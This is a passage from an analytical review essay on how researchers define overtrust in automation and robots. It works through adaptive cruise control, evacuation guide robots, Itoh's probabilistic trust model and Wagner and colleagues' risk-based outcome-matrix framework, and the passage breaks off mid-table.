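# Defining overtrust in robots and autonomous systems

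## Trust, reliance and capability

Overtrust is excessive trust in a machine. It has long been a concern in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and researchers on human-robot interaction now study it too. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a typical case, the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper also mentions the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. People can also trust machines too little. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

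Few people would dispute that the ship's crew trusted the navigation system too much, but "too much" is harder to define. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, finds that overtrust lacks both conceptual clarity and a shared framework. Part of the difficulty is that researchers often conflate trust, reliance and capability, which are different things.

### A car and a guide robot

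Adaptive cruise control is a driver-assistance system that controls the accelerator and, within limits, the brake. The car holds the speed the driver sets, but behind a slower vehicle it slows down and keeps a set time gap.

*Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems* (Itoh) describes systems that detect the vehicle ahead with a laser radar, which picks up the reflectors on that vehicle's tail. The radar cannot distinguish these from the reflectors on guardrails. To stop the car from braking for guardrails, engineers made the system ignore reflectors that are stationary or whose speed relative to the car is very large. As a result, the system also ignores a stopped car at the end of a traffic jam. One system sold in Japan ignored anything slower than 20 km/h.

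Braking force is another limit. The system in Itoh's driving simulator could slow the car at no more than 0.25 G, so the driver had to brake for any harder stop. It worked only between 5 and 100 km/h, so the driver also had to bring the car to a halt. Itoh was writing around 2012, and these limits don't indicate what cars on sale today can do.

A system that follows the vehicle ahead can become dangerous when that vehicle changes lanes and reveals a line of stationary cars. The system has not failed, but it does not brake because it has no moving vehicle to follow. Itoh cites a 1995 simulator experiment by Nilsson in which some drivers failed to intervene when approaching a stopped queue because they believed the system would deal with it. Larsson found in 2011 that people who used such systems on real roads did not adequately understand their limits either.

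The other example is a robot that leads people out of a building during a fire alarm. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, each participant first saw how a robot behaved in a non-emergency task. Then the alarms went off, artificial smoke spread, and the participant chose whether to follow the robot. People followed it even after a faulty demonstration, though it is harder than it seems to judge whether they were wrong to do so.

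Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, draw on four years of evacuation studies with more than 2,000 people. They stress that an evacuee has no control over the robot, unlike a driver, who can brake at any moment. The evacuee is in physical danger and can only compare the robot's directions with their own idea of where the exit is.

### Three definitions of trust

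*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust in the workplace as one party's willingness to make itself vulnerable to what another party does. The first party expects the other to do something important to the first party, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control the other. For example, a supervisor who is willing to give an employee an important account trusts that employee. In this model, the supervisor takes a risk only when they actually hand the account over.

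For Lee and See, trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person to reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine. They draw on a framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, which runs from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and then behaviour. Beliefs are the information a person has, an attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs that includes feeling, and an intention is a decision to act in some way. Mayer's willingness is an intention, so Lee and See place trust one step earlier.

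Wagner, Robinette and Howard define trust as a belief that the other party will act "in a manner that mitigates the trustor's risk", where the trustor is the person who trusts and has already put something at stake. They wanted a definition that a programmer could build into a robot. They chose "risk" over "vulnerability" because it was easier to compute, and "belief" because it already had an established meaning in game theory, where it helps to estimate how likely the other party is to take a particular action. In their example, the trust fall, one player leans backwards if they believe that another will catch them before they hit the floor.

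A driver on the motorway usually believes that the car will slow down behind a van ahead, feels comfortable about it, and is willing to take their foot off the pedals. But the belief, the feeling and the willingness don't always occur together. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, describe someone who says they trust their navigation system to find the best route in rush hour and then takes their usual road anyway. In their account, people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is trust as an intention. This fits the model of Mayer and colleagues, in which a person acts only if trust exceeds the perceived risk. A questionnaire and an observed choice can therefore give different answers about the same person without either being wrong.

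Some sociologists would object to using the word "trust" for machines. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, point out that a robot can disappoint a person but cannot betray them, and that nobody can sensibly demand that a robot treat them as they deserve. On this strict view, people rely on robots rather than trust them. Mayer's definition is similarly restricted to another party whom the trustor perceives as acting with a will of its own. These are good reasons to keep the moral sense of trust for people. They matter less for overtrust, because the crew of the Royal Majesty could expect too much of a navigation system without thinking that it owed them anything. To define overtrust, it is enough to treat trust as a person's expectation that a system will serve their goals, or reduce their risk, in a situation where they could come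 to harm.

### Trust and reliance

A person relies on a system when they let it act or follow what it tells them, whatever they believe about it. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Reliance also depends on a person's confidence in their own skill. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, describes early work suggesting that operators use automation when they trust it more than themselves, and take manual control when they trust themselves more. A later study with a higher level of automation did not find this pattern, so it applies to some systems at most.

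A person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. An evacuee who sees no other way out will follow a robot they think is probably wrong. Wagner, Robinette and Howard acknowledge that an onlooker may mistake a choice for a sign of trust when the person felt they had no other option.

Researchers know that trust and reliance differ but often fail to separate them in their measurements. Itoh and Inagaki (2013), in *Human's Overtrust in and Overreliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, note that writers often use overtrust and overreliance as synonyms. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of studies of AI advice, which have used how often users follow the system's predictions to measure both trust and reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance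 to build human-compatible AI* (2025) helpfully treats overreliance as an action rather than a feeling, but also as a consequence of excessive trust, which seems too narrow. A tired driver may rely on cruise control when they should not, even if they trust it very little. Overreliance is better defined as relying on a system when one should not, for whatever reason.

### Capability and reliability

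Reliability is how often a system succeeds at a task it attempts. Lewis and colleagues explain that experimenters usually treat it as a constant error rate, such as the share of targets a system misclassifies. Experimenters study faults separately, as single, more drastic events, such as a controller failure that makes the whole system behave erratically.

Capability is broader than reliability, because it covers what a system can do, in which situations, and how often it succeeds in them. A cruise control that slows the car correctly in 9,999 out of every 10,000 approaches to a moving vehicle is highly reliable at that task. That figure doesn't show how it will respond to a stationary lorry, which is outside its operating limits, the set of situations its engineers designed it to handle. Likewise, a guide robot that finds the exit every time on an ordinary working day may still be unable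 to find a way round a corridor full of smoke.

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, given its capability and purpose. Lee and See list three kinds of information relevant to it: how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A driver gets the first kind by driving. The other two, which would reveal the problem with stationary cars, have to come from another source, such as the owner's manual.

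### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced four terms that the field still uses. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result, and they hold that it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

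False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the dangerous event is. For example, a fire alarm might catch 99 per cent of fires and go off by mistake on one day in a hundred. If a fire breaks out on one day in ten thousand, about a hundred false alarms will sound for every real one. People who ignore this alarm are right that its warnings are almost always false, but they will also ignore it when there is a fire.

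Misuse and disuse describe what people do, while calibration describes how well a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Above the line, trust exceeds capability, which they call overtrust and expect to lead to misuse. Below it, trust falls short of capability, and disuse tends to follow. Lee and See call this distrust, but undertrust is a better name because a person can trust a good system somewhat less than it deserves without distrusting it.

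The graph is a simplification, because a driver should not have a single level of trust in a cruise control that handles moving cars well and stationary ones not at all. Lee and See use the term specificity for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. They also describe resolution, which is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A driver whose trust has low specificity might trust the system about as much as its average performance deserves and still drive into a line of stopped cars.

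Designers who aim for calibration, rather than as much trust as possible, may need to lower people's trust as well as raise it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends showing people who trust a robot too much the conditions under which it may fail, and demonstrating what it can do to people who trust it too little.

Definitions of overtrust differ on what makes trust excessive, so they can classify the same case differently. Suppose a driver has read the manual, knows that the cruise control will not brake for a stationary car, and looks down at a phone just as the van ahead changes lanes and reveals one. By Lee and See's definition this is not overtrust, because the driver expects nothing from the system that it cannot do. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, treat overtrust as a misunderstanding of risk, so the answer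 depends on whether the driver underestimated the chance that the system would fail to brake, or the harm if it did. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, would count this driver, because their looser definition requires only that a person "at least uses" a system beyond its capabilities. A researcher who quizzes drivers about the system's limits would therefore miss a case that a researcher who records their braking would catch. The definitions also matter for choosing a remedy, since a clearer manual might help a driver who did not know the limit, but a warning to look back at the road would do more good for this one.

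## Overtrust as trust beyond what the system can do

On the simplest account, a person overtrusts a system when they expect it to do more than it can. Lee and See's graph of trust against capability is based on this idea.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

If a household robot picks up a cup successfully 60 per cent of the time, someone who expects about six successes in ten attempts has well-calibrated trust, and someone who expects nine in ten overtrusts the robot.

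Resolution is how closely changes in trust follow changes in capability. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* gives the example of a user who trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60 or 90 per cent of the time. If this user expects 75 per cent in both cases, they overtrust the robot by 15 percentage points at the lower rate and undertrust it by 15 at the higher rate, so the errors average to zero.

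People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See cite several studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's changed little. They suggest that generally trusting people may adjust their trust better, partly because of a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. In that experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. The result comes from a single condition, in which the automation's reliability stayed constant, and Lee and See propose their explanation only as something to investigate. Still, the result is a reason not to equate a trusting disposition with overtrust.

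The specificity of trust can be functional or temporal. If a driver trusts every function of a cruise control system equally, that trust lacks functional specificity. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* describes the same mistake in a person who has seen a robot grasp objects reliably and assumes that it will also hand them over safely.

Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including changes caused by the surroundings. A guide robot that uses a camera may navigate a clear corridor well but do poorly once smoke fills it. A person whose trust has high temporal specificity expects less of the robot as soon as the smoke appears, before it takes a wrong turn. A person whose trust follows only the robot's long-term record would expect as much as before.

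All three properties require comparing trust with capability, which is difficult in practice. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which has no natural unit, while capability is usually measured as a success rate. It isn't clear whether a trust rating of six out of seven on a questionnaire is higher or lower than a success rate of 90 per cent.

Some researchers have tried to identify overtrust without comparing trust to what the system can do. For *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 711 people about facial recognition for law enforcement and 227 about biometric payment. Participants watched a short video and then rated their trust on a seven-step scale, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". Beltrão and colleagues treat the top answer as a sign of possible overtrust and recommend trust in the moderate-to-high range. They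 rightly say that researchers must interpret the scores in context. But complete trust might be warranted if a system works well enough, and the surveys asked about hypothetical uses without measuring how well either system worked.

### Itoh's probabilistic model

Itoh put trust and capability on the same scale by expressing both as probabilities. Itoh also did this to account for the different dimensions of trust, which, in Itoh's view, the idea of calibration had left out. That criticism is fair to Lee and See's graph, which has a single axis for trust, but a little unfair to Lee and See themselves, who discuss specificity and distinguish a system's performance, process and purpose.

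The model starts with a list of the situations that the engineers designed the system to handle, in other words its operating limits. Each situation has some chance of arising, and in each one the system has some chance of doing its job. Its trustworthiness is the average chance of success, weighted by how often the situations arise:

$$T_d = \sum_i P_d(A \mid s_i)\,P_d(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a situation on the list, and Itoh calls the list $S_d$. The subscript $d$ stands for design. $A$ is the event that the system carries out its required function, $F_a$. The probabilities of the situations add up to one.

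The driver's trust has the same form:

$$T_h = \sum_i P_h(\text{“}A\text{”} \mid s'_i)\,P_h(s'_i)$$

Every term now comes from the driver, and $h$ stands for human. The list, $S_h$, contains the situations in which the driver thinks the system may work. The driver also estimates the chance of meeting each one and the chance that the system will succeed in it. $A$ is in quotation marks because success now means carrying out whatever function the driver expects, $F_h$.

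Itoh illustrates this with the cruise control that can brake at no more than 0.25 G. Half of all situations need braking of up to 0.05 G, 30 per cent need between 0.05 and 0.15 G, and 20 per cent need between 0.15 and 0.25 G. The system always succeeds in the two gentler classes and fails once in ten times in the hardest. Its trustworthiness is therefore

$$T_d = 1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.98$$

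The driver in the example believes that the system can brake at up to about 0.2 G. They divide situations into those that need up to 0.1 G, which they think make up 60 per cent, and those that need between 0.1 and 0.2 G, which make up the rest. The system has never let them down in either, so they expect certain success in both:

$$T_h = 1 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.4 = 1.0$$

The driver's trust is higher than the system's trustworthiness, yet Itoh says this is clearly not overtrust. The two figures are averages over different sets of braking situations. The driver's 1.0 covers braking up to 0.2 G, while the system's 0.98 also covers harder braking, for which this driver does not expect to depend on the car. Complete trust is not suspicious in itself either, because a system that never fails deserves it. Itoh adds that a designer who learns only that $T_h$ is larger than $T_d$ has little idea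 what to change.

The comparison can also fail in the other direction. Suppose a driver thinks that nine situations in ten involve a moving vehicle and one in ten a stationary queue, and that the system succeeds in 97 per cent of the first kind and 80 per cent of the second. The driver's overall trust is 0.873 + 0.08, or about 0.95, which is below 0.98. But the driver expects the car to brake for a stationary queue, and it will not.

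Trustworthiness in this sense also depends on which situations the engineers list. Itoh accepts this and treats situations that need more than 0.25 G as outside the system's scope, so failures there don't count against it. But if the engineers also removed the hardest class from the example, the same car would score 1.0 instead of 0.98. A high score is therefore informative only if the reader knows which situations were listed.

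### Three kinds of overtrust

Itoh calls trust excessive if at least one of three conditions holds, rather than comparing the totals. The labels used here for the conditions, "reliability", "range" and "function", are not Itoh's.

The reliability condition holds when the driver overestimates the chance of success in some situation within the operating limits:

$$P_h(\text{“}A\text{”} \mid s) > P_d(A \mid s), \quad s \in S_d$$

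In principle, this kind of overtrust should never happen, because a system ought to succeed every time in the situations its engineers designed it for, and nobody can expect more than certain success. But systems do malfunction. Itoh connects such overtrust with reduced vigilance against malfunctions, but thinks the main task is to make the system more reliable.

The range condition holds when the driver expects success in at least one situation outside the operating limits, so that $S_h$ contains something that $S_d$ does not:

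$$S_h \setminus S_d \neq \varnothing$$

For example, a driver overtrusts a cruise control system that can brake at no more than 0.25 G if they expect it to prevent a crash that requires harder braking. Itoh suspects that drivers form such expectations by extrapolating from easy situations to more difficult ones they have never tested, which Itoh calls a ripple effect.

The function condition holds when the driver is mistaken about what the system is for, so that $F_h$ is not equivalent to $F_a$. Itoh's example is a driver who expects the car to slow down for a stopped vehicle at the end of a traffic jam.

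The guide robot can fit any of the three. If its engineers built it to lead people out through smoke and it takes a wrong turn one time in twenty, an evacuee who thinks it never makes mistakes overestimates its reliability. If they built it to guide people only through clear corridors, an evacuee who expects it to cope with smoke overestimates its range. If its job is to show visitors to meeting rooms and it has no information about emergency exits, an evacuee who follows it to find an exit is mistaken about its function.

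The distinction between range and function is less firm than these examples suggest. The cruise control's failure to brake for a stopped car can be described as a missing function (braking for stationary objects) or as a situation outside the range of an existing one (slowing down for vehicles ahead). The choice matters because Itoh, who observed both kinds of mistake in a driving simulator, proposes different remedies. For a mistake about range, a display on the instrument panel can show how close the car is to its braking limit. Itoh knew of no established method for correcting a mistake about function, and left open whether a better interface could do it or only education and training.

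### Testing the conditions

The conditions are more informative than a comparison of totals, but they don't always give the answer that Itoh intends.

The worked example has a problem because the driver and the engineers divide the situations differently. The driver's class of "0.1 to 0.2 G" does not appear on the engineers' list, so the range condition, read literally, would hold for this driver and for anyone else who divides situations differently from the engineers. The lists can be compared only if both use finer classes, with boundaries at 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 G.

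Once they do, it is unclear whether the reliability condition holds for braking between 0.15 and 0.2 G. The driver is certain that the system will succeed there, but this band belongs to the engineers' hardest class, in which the system fails one time in ten. If the failures are spread evenly over that class, the driver expects a success rate of 100 per cent when the actual rate is 90 per cent, so the reliability condition holds and the driver overtrusts the system. If all the failures happen above 0.2 G, the driver is right. In that case, with the class split evenly at 0.2 G, the system would succeed every time in the lower half and 80 per cent of the time in the upper half, and its trustworthiness would still be 0.98. The example is sound only if all the failures happen above 0.2 G, as Itoh suggests by describing the failure as one of decelerating at 0.25 G.

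On the first reading, the driver may have had no warning. If each attempt to brake that hard has a 0.9 chance of success, someone who had watched ten attempts would have a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, chance of never having seen the car fail. The condition would still hold for that person, because it compares what they expect with what is true, regardless of what they could have known.

This definition also ignores how far trust exceeds reliability. A driver who is certain that the car will slow down for a moving vehicle counts as overtrusting it even if it does so 9,999 times out of 10,000. Real machines occasionally fail, so nearly everyone who feels sure of one also counts as overtrusting it. To call some of these errors harmless, a researcher has to consider the consequences of a failure, and therefore risk.

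The formula for the function condition is too broad. Suppose a driver thinks that cruise control only holds a set speed, when it also slows down for vehicles ahead. The expected function is not equivalent to the real one, so the driver meets the condition for overtrust despite expecting too little. Itoh evidently did not mean this, because the accompanying explanation describes a person who expects work that the automation "is not designed to provide". The condition should therefore require that the driver expect at least one thing the system was not built to do. A person can still overtrust and undertrust the same system at once, for instance by expecting it to steer when it can't and not expecting it to keep its distance when it can.

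The range condition has a different weakness, because a system's operating limits can differ from its actual capability. Suppose that engineers rate a system for braking up to 0.25 G, but it reliably manages 0.3 G on a dry road. A driver who expects it to handle 0.28 G on that road has gone beyond the operating limits, so the range condition holds, yet the car will do what they expect. Lee and See would not call this overtrust, since the driver's trust does not exceed the system's capability. Their answer seems better, because if printed limits decided the matter, a manufacturer could make its customers guilty of overtrust by writing a stricter manual. Going beyond the limits is still unwise when the driver has no good evidence of what happens there, but that alone does not make it overtrust.

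Finally, the conditions do not cover a driver who is wrong only about how often difficult situations arise. Suppose a driver knows the system's success rates exactly, including the 90 per cent in the hardest class, but thinks that hard braking is needed once in a hundred situations instead of once in five. Their overall trust is 0.99 + 0.009, or 0.999, so they expect one failure in a thousand situations when they should expect one in fifty. None of the three conditions holds, because the driver is right about the system in every situation, about its range and about its function. Whether this is overtrust depends on whether the term should cover mistakes about the road as well as about the system.

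### Asking people for probabilities

To apply the model, a researcher has to find out what probabilities people have in mind, if any. Itoh doubts that people can always give probabilities that obey the axioms of probability. For example, a driver might say they are 90 per cent sure the car will brake and, when asked separately, that there is a 30 per cent chance it won't.

Itoh suggests the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence as a possible way around this, because it allows a person to leave part of their belief uncommitted. A driver who is new to the car might assign 0.6 to success and 0.1 to failure, and leave the remaining 0.3 undecided. Their belief in success is then at least 0.6 and could be as high as 0.9. This is probably closer to how a new driver feels, but it makes the reliability condition harder to apply. If the car really succeeds 80 per cent of the time, that rate falls between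 0.6 and 0.9, so it is unclear whether the driver overtrusts the car. One could require the committed belief alone to exceed the real success rate, in which case this driver would not be overtrusting. Itoh does not rewrite the conditions to fit the theory.

Most studies ask for ratings instead, which brings back the problem of units. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 101 people who judged real robots online. The robots performed 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator. Before each video, participants saw some combination of the robot's success rate at the task, its success rate at a similar task, and descriptions of how it might fail. They then rated how confident they were that the robot would succeed and whether they would trust it to do the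 task on its own.

The success rate explained about a quarter of the variation in participants' trust, so their trust had some resolution. Its calibration is harder to judge. When participants gave the highest confidence rating, the success rate they had seen averaged only about 76 per cent, which Sheidlower and colleagues read as a possible sign of miscalibration. It may be one, but a person can strongly agree that they are confident in a robot and still expect it to fail one time in four.

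The researchers also converted the ratings into predictions of success or failure. Participants who saw the robot's success rate at the task were right 61.9 per cent of the time, more often than without it. The average success rate was about 66 per cent, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. However, the researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, which may understate how well people can predict the robot's success.

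The difficulty of eliciting probabilities affects the reliability condition most. A researcher can find out whether someone overestimates a system's range or mistakes its function by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether the car will brake for a stopped lorry.

### Robots without operating limits

The model requires a list of situations to exist, though users often haven't seen it. Itoh notes that carmakers sometimes keep confidential the speed below which a cruise control ignores the vehicle ahead. A driver of such a car can exceed its limits with no way to look them up, even though its engineers know them.

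A general-purpose robot may have no such list. Many of these robots run on a generalist policy, a single model that usually takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces the robot's movements. Sheidlower and colleagues expect that users will inevitably ask these robots to do tasks they were never trained or tested on. Nobody has written down $S_d$ for such a robot, so there is nothing to sum over and no boundary to cross, and its function is roughly whatever the user asks for. The objection to the capability account is that such a robot has no fixed capability for trust to exceed.

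But a robot with no published limits still has limits. If someone asks it to put a vase on a shelf, it will succeed at some rate under those conditions, whether or not anyone has measured the rate. Participants in a workshop reported by Aroyo and colleagues found it hard to settle on necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust, but they agreed that the term refers to situations where a system's expected performance exceeds its "actual constraints". The definition therefore still applies to such a robot, although nobody can say whether its owner overtrusts it until someone measures what it can do.

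Researchers have started to measure what robots can do. *RoboArena* (2025) compared generalist policies on real robots across a wide range of tasks. The policies coped well with different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, and did best when the goal was simple and visible. They struggled with precise alignment, with reasoning over several steps, and with instructions that depended on an object's colour or type. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, found low success rates overall, which fell further as tasks became longer. For most policies, they also fell as the number of objects in the scene grew. Many attempts failed only in the final stages, so a success rate alone understates what the policies can do.

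Capability therefore seems better described by a profile over many conditions than by a single number, and testing every combination on a real robot would take too long. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) is about doing this kind of testing, which it calls factor-based evaluation, efficiently. It reports that earlier benchmarks found policies more sensitive to camera viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background texture. This is in some tension with the strength that *RoboArena* found in handling different viewpoints, although a policy can handle a new viewpoint fairly well and still lose more performance from it than from a change of lighting.

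*X2Real* (2026) uses three simulated tasks to test the most a policy can do. The robot has to stack 15 blocks, press buttons in a sequence of more than ten colours, and solve a five-layer Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. The results are useful for comparing policies, but they don't show whether an owner can leave the robot alone with a vase.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses "operational envelope" for the tasks and environments in which one can expect a policy to perform competently. The envelope could replace $S_d$ in Itoh's model, though researchers discover it by testing instead of specifying it in advance. In March 2026, even the most capable manipulation policies covered only a small fraction of the behaviours that general use requires. An owner who assumes that a robot of that generation can do any household task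 is overestimating its range, even if nobody can draw the boundary exactly.

Someone still has to decide which untested tasks are similar enough to the tested ones. In the study by Sheidlower and colleagues, 19 participants said that the usefulness of a robot's past results depended on how similar the tasks were. To match similar tasks for the study, the researchers tried automatic methods, including asking language models, but found that having three people do it by hand gave the most consistent results. A robot could instead estimate its own chance of success at a new task, and participants were almost evenly split between preferring such estimates and preferring real records. The study used recorded success rates as the "estimates", so it did not test whether a robot can produce accurate ones.

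A robot's capability can also change over time. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* points out that a learned policy may improve while the user's understanding of it stays the same, or that the hardware may wear while the user's confidence grows through uneventful use. A person can therefore begin to overtrust a robot without changing their beliefs about it, for example because its gripper has weakened. The paper recommends studying people over repeated sessions and comparing their estimates of particular limits, such as success rate, sensing range and tolerance of contact, with measured values. It also recommends reporting overestimates and underestimates separately, so that a user's overestimate of the robot's grip doesn't cancel out their underestimate of its sensors.

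Because capability is so hard to establish, overtrust could instead be defined by what the person understands. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) come close to this in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, where they write that a perfectly safe system that nobody understands produces either blanket rejection or blind acceptance, and call the blind acceptance overtrust. On the capability account, blind acceptance of such a system is not overtrust, because a perfectly safe system deserves full trust, and Itoh says that such trust is never excessive. Calling it overtrust also fits poorly with their own description of overtrust as confidence in a system that does not warrant it.

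They are right, though, that blind acceptance is a problem, because the person would have trusted an unsafe system just as much. The person's trust matches the system's capability only by luck, and in Lee and See's terms it has no resolution.

Researchers can look for poor resolution without knowing a robot's exact success rate, as long as they know where it does better and worse. For example, most of the policies in *RoboLab* succeeded less often among many objects. If a robot has this weakness, an owner who trusts it equally to clear a crowded kitchen counter and a nearly empty one must be wrong about at least one of them. Only a measured success rate would show whether the owner expects too much on the crowded counter or too little on the other.

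## Overtrust as misjudged risk

Itoh's conditions don't cover a driver whose only mistake is underestimating how often hard braking happens. If overtrust is a mistake about risk, this driver overtrusts the car.

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, quoted in a review by Aroyo and colleagues, define overtrust as a situation in which a person misunderstands the risk of an action. The person underestimates the loss they would suffer if the robot failed, the chance that it will fail, or both. Under this definition, a driver overtrusts a car whether they are wrong about the road or the brakes, because either mistake makes a failure seem less likely than it is.

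### An earlier wording

In *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, a chapter on robots in children's healthcare, Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017) say a person overtrusts a robot when they accept a risk because they believe the robot can do something it cannot, or accept too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it.

One example is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a child walk. In a hospital the child would presumably not climb stairs or cross uneven floors, but at home they might do both, and perhaps go out in the rain. A parent who allows the child to use stairs when the exoskeleton can't manage them wrongly believes it can. If the exoskeleton usually manages stairs, a parent who leaves the child alone on them, expecting it to prevent a fall, may be accepting too much risk.

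Wagner and colleagues describe a survey in which most parents expected their children to run, jump or climb in such a device. The children's average age was under nine, and 62 per cent of the parents would typically or completely trust their child to handle risky situations. These answers are worrying, but they don't establish that the parents overtrust the device. Overtrust depends on what the device can do and what the parents think would happen if it failed.

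The 2018 definition covers belief in a function the robot lacks, because the robot will always fail at that function and anyone who expects success underestimates the chance of failure. The 2017 phrase "too much risk" is harder to restate in these terms. It doesn't specify how much is too much, and a person could accept too much risk while estimating everything correctly. The 2018 definition requires a mistake, which a researcher can look for by comparing the person's estimates with the facts.

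However, the newer definition no longer mentions accepting a risk, so someone who misjudges a robot they would never go near seems to count as overtrusting it. The group's definition of trust probably rules this out, because it applies only to people who have put something at stake.

### The trust fall as an outcome matrix

The framework behind the definition comes from Wagner and colleagues, who represent a decision to trust as an outcome matrix. This is a table from game theory that shows what a person gets for each combination of their own action and the other party's. In a trust fall, one player chooses whether to lean back and the other chooses whether to catch. The values here are invented:

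| | Partner catches | Partner does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Player leans back | 10 | −90 |
| Player stays upright | 0 | 0 |

The framework assumes the player has to act before knowing what the partner will do. It sets four conditions for a situation to call for trust. In the formulas, $T$ is the trusting action (leaning back) and $N$ is the alternative (staying upright). The partner either maintains trust ($M$) or violates it ($V$). The player's outcome is $o$.

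Leaning back must expose the player to a loss that depends on the partner and is large enough to affect the decision:

$$o_{T,M} - o_{T,V} > \varepsilon_1$$

In the example the loss is 10 − (−90), or 100. Staying upright, by contrast, must lead to roughly the same outcome whatever the partner does:

$$|o_{N,M} - o_{N,V}| < \varepsilon_2$$

The player must also do best by trusting a partner who catches, and worst by trusting one who doesn't, with staying upright in between:

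$$o_{T,M} > o_N > o_{T,V}$$

Finally, the player must think the partner is likely to catch them, so that $p(M) > k$ for some large enough $k$. The constants $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $k$ probably differ from person to person.

The matrix separates the partner's reliability from the harm that a failure would cause. Wagner and Robinette (2016), in *Towards Robots that Trust*, point out that a trust fall is much riskier over broken glass than over grass, whoever is catching, and that it is also riskier for an elderly player. In both cases the −90 becomes a larger loss while the chance of a catch stays the same, so measuring only the partner's reliability would not show the difference in risk.

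### Testing the conditions with stories

Wagner and Robinette tested whether ordinary people recognise that these situations call for trust. They turned matrices into short stories about two characters who were investing money, finding their way somewhere or hiring an employee. In a typical matrix that met the conditions, a character who took part received $2,000 if the other performed well and nothing otherwise, while one who stayed out received $400 either way.

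Each story ended with a decision, and participants said whether they agreed that the decision indicated trust. In pilot studies, words such as "invest", "follow" and "hire" had led some people to see trust regardless of the amounts, so the researchers wrote about performing "an action" instead.

The 128 participants read 12 stories each and gave 1,536 answers. Wagner and colleagues later put the total at 1,920, but their counts of 640 answers about trust stories and 896 about the others add up to 1,536. Participants agreed with the framework in 93 per cent of answers about stories that met the conditions and 66 per cent of answers about those that did not. The correlation between the framework's predictions and the answers was 0.59, which is strong for a study of this kind.

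Some of the stories involve no trust under the framework, and participants did not always agree. Agreement was 83 per cent when all four outcomes were equal, 62 per cent when the character gained most from a partner who broke their trust, and 36 per cent when the outcome depended entirely on the partner and was best if the partner performed well. The last case involves no trust under the framework because the character's own choice makes no difference, but in nearly two thirds of the answers participants judged that there was trust. Many commented that one character trusted the other's performance.

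A passenger on a driverless train that has already left the station is in much the same position, and most people would probably say the passenger trusts the train. In everyday use, then, trust seems to require an expectation and something to lose, but not necessarily a choice.

The 93 per cent figure may also be slightly inflated. Participants saw trust in a third of the answers about stories that lacked it, so some of them may have tended to see trust regardless of the story. The study supports the framework's account of when a situation calls for trust, but it doesn't test the definition of overtrust because it didn't ask whether a character trusted the other too much.

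### Loss times probability

The framework calculates the risk of trusting as the loss from a violation multiplied by its probability:

$$R = (o_{T,M} - o_{T,V}) \times p(V)$$

The person compares $R$ with a personal threshold, $\theta$, and presumably goes ahead if $R$ is lower. Wagner and colleagues call $\theta$ the person's risk aversion, although in this comparison a higher value means that the person will accept more risk. The threshold can differ by type of risk, so a wealthy person may gamble with money and still avoid emotional risks. The loss also depends on the person. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015) notes that the risk of losing $10 is likely to affect the behaviour of people near poverty more than that of wealthy people.

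People act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Suppose that a guide robot takes a wrong turn one time in ten during a fire, and that a wrong turn would cost the evacuee 100 units of harm. The real risk is 100 × 0.1, or 10. The table shows how five evacuees might see it, with invented numbers throughout:

| Evacuee | Expected loss | Expected chance of failure | Perceived risk | Threshold | Follows the robot? |
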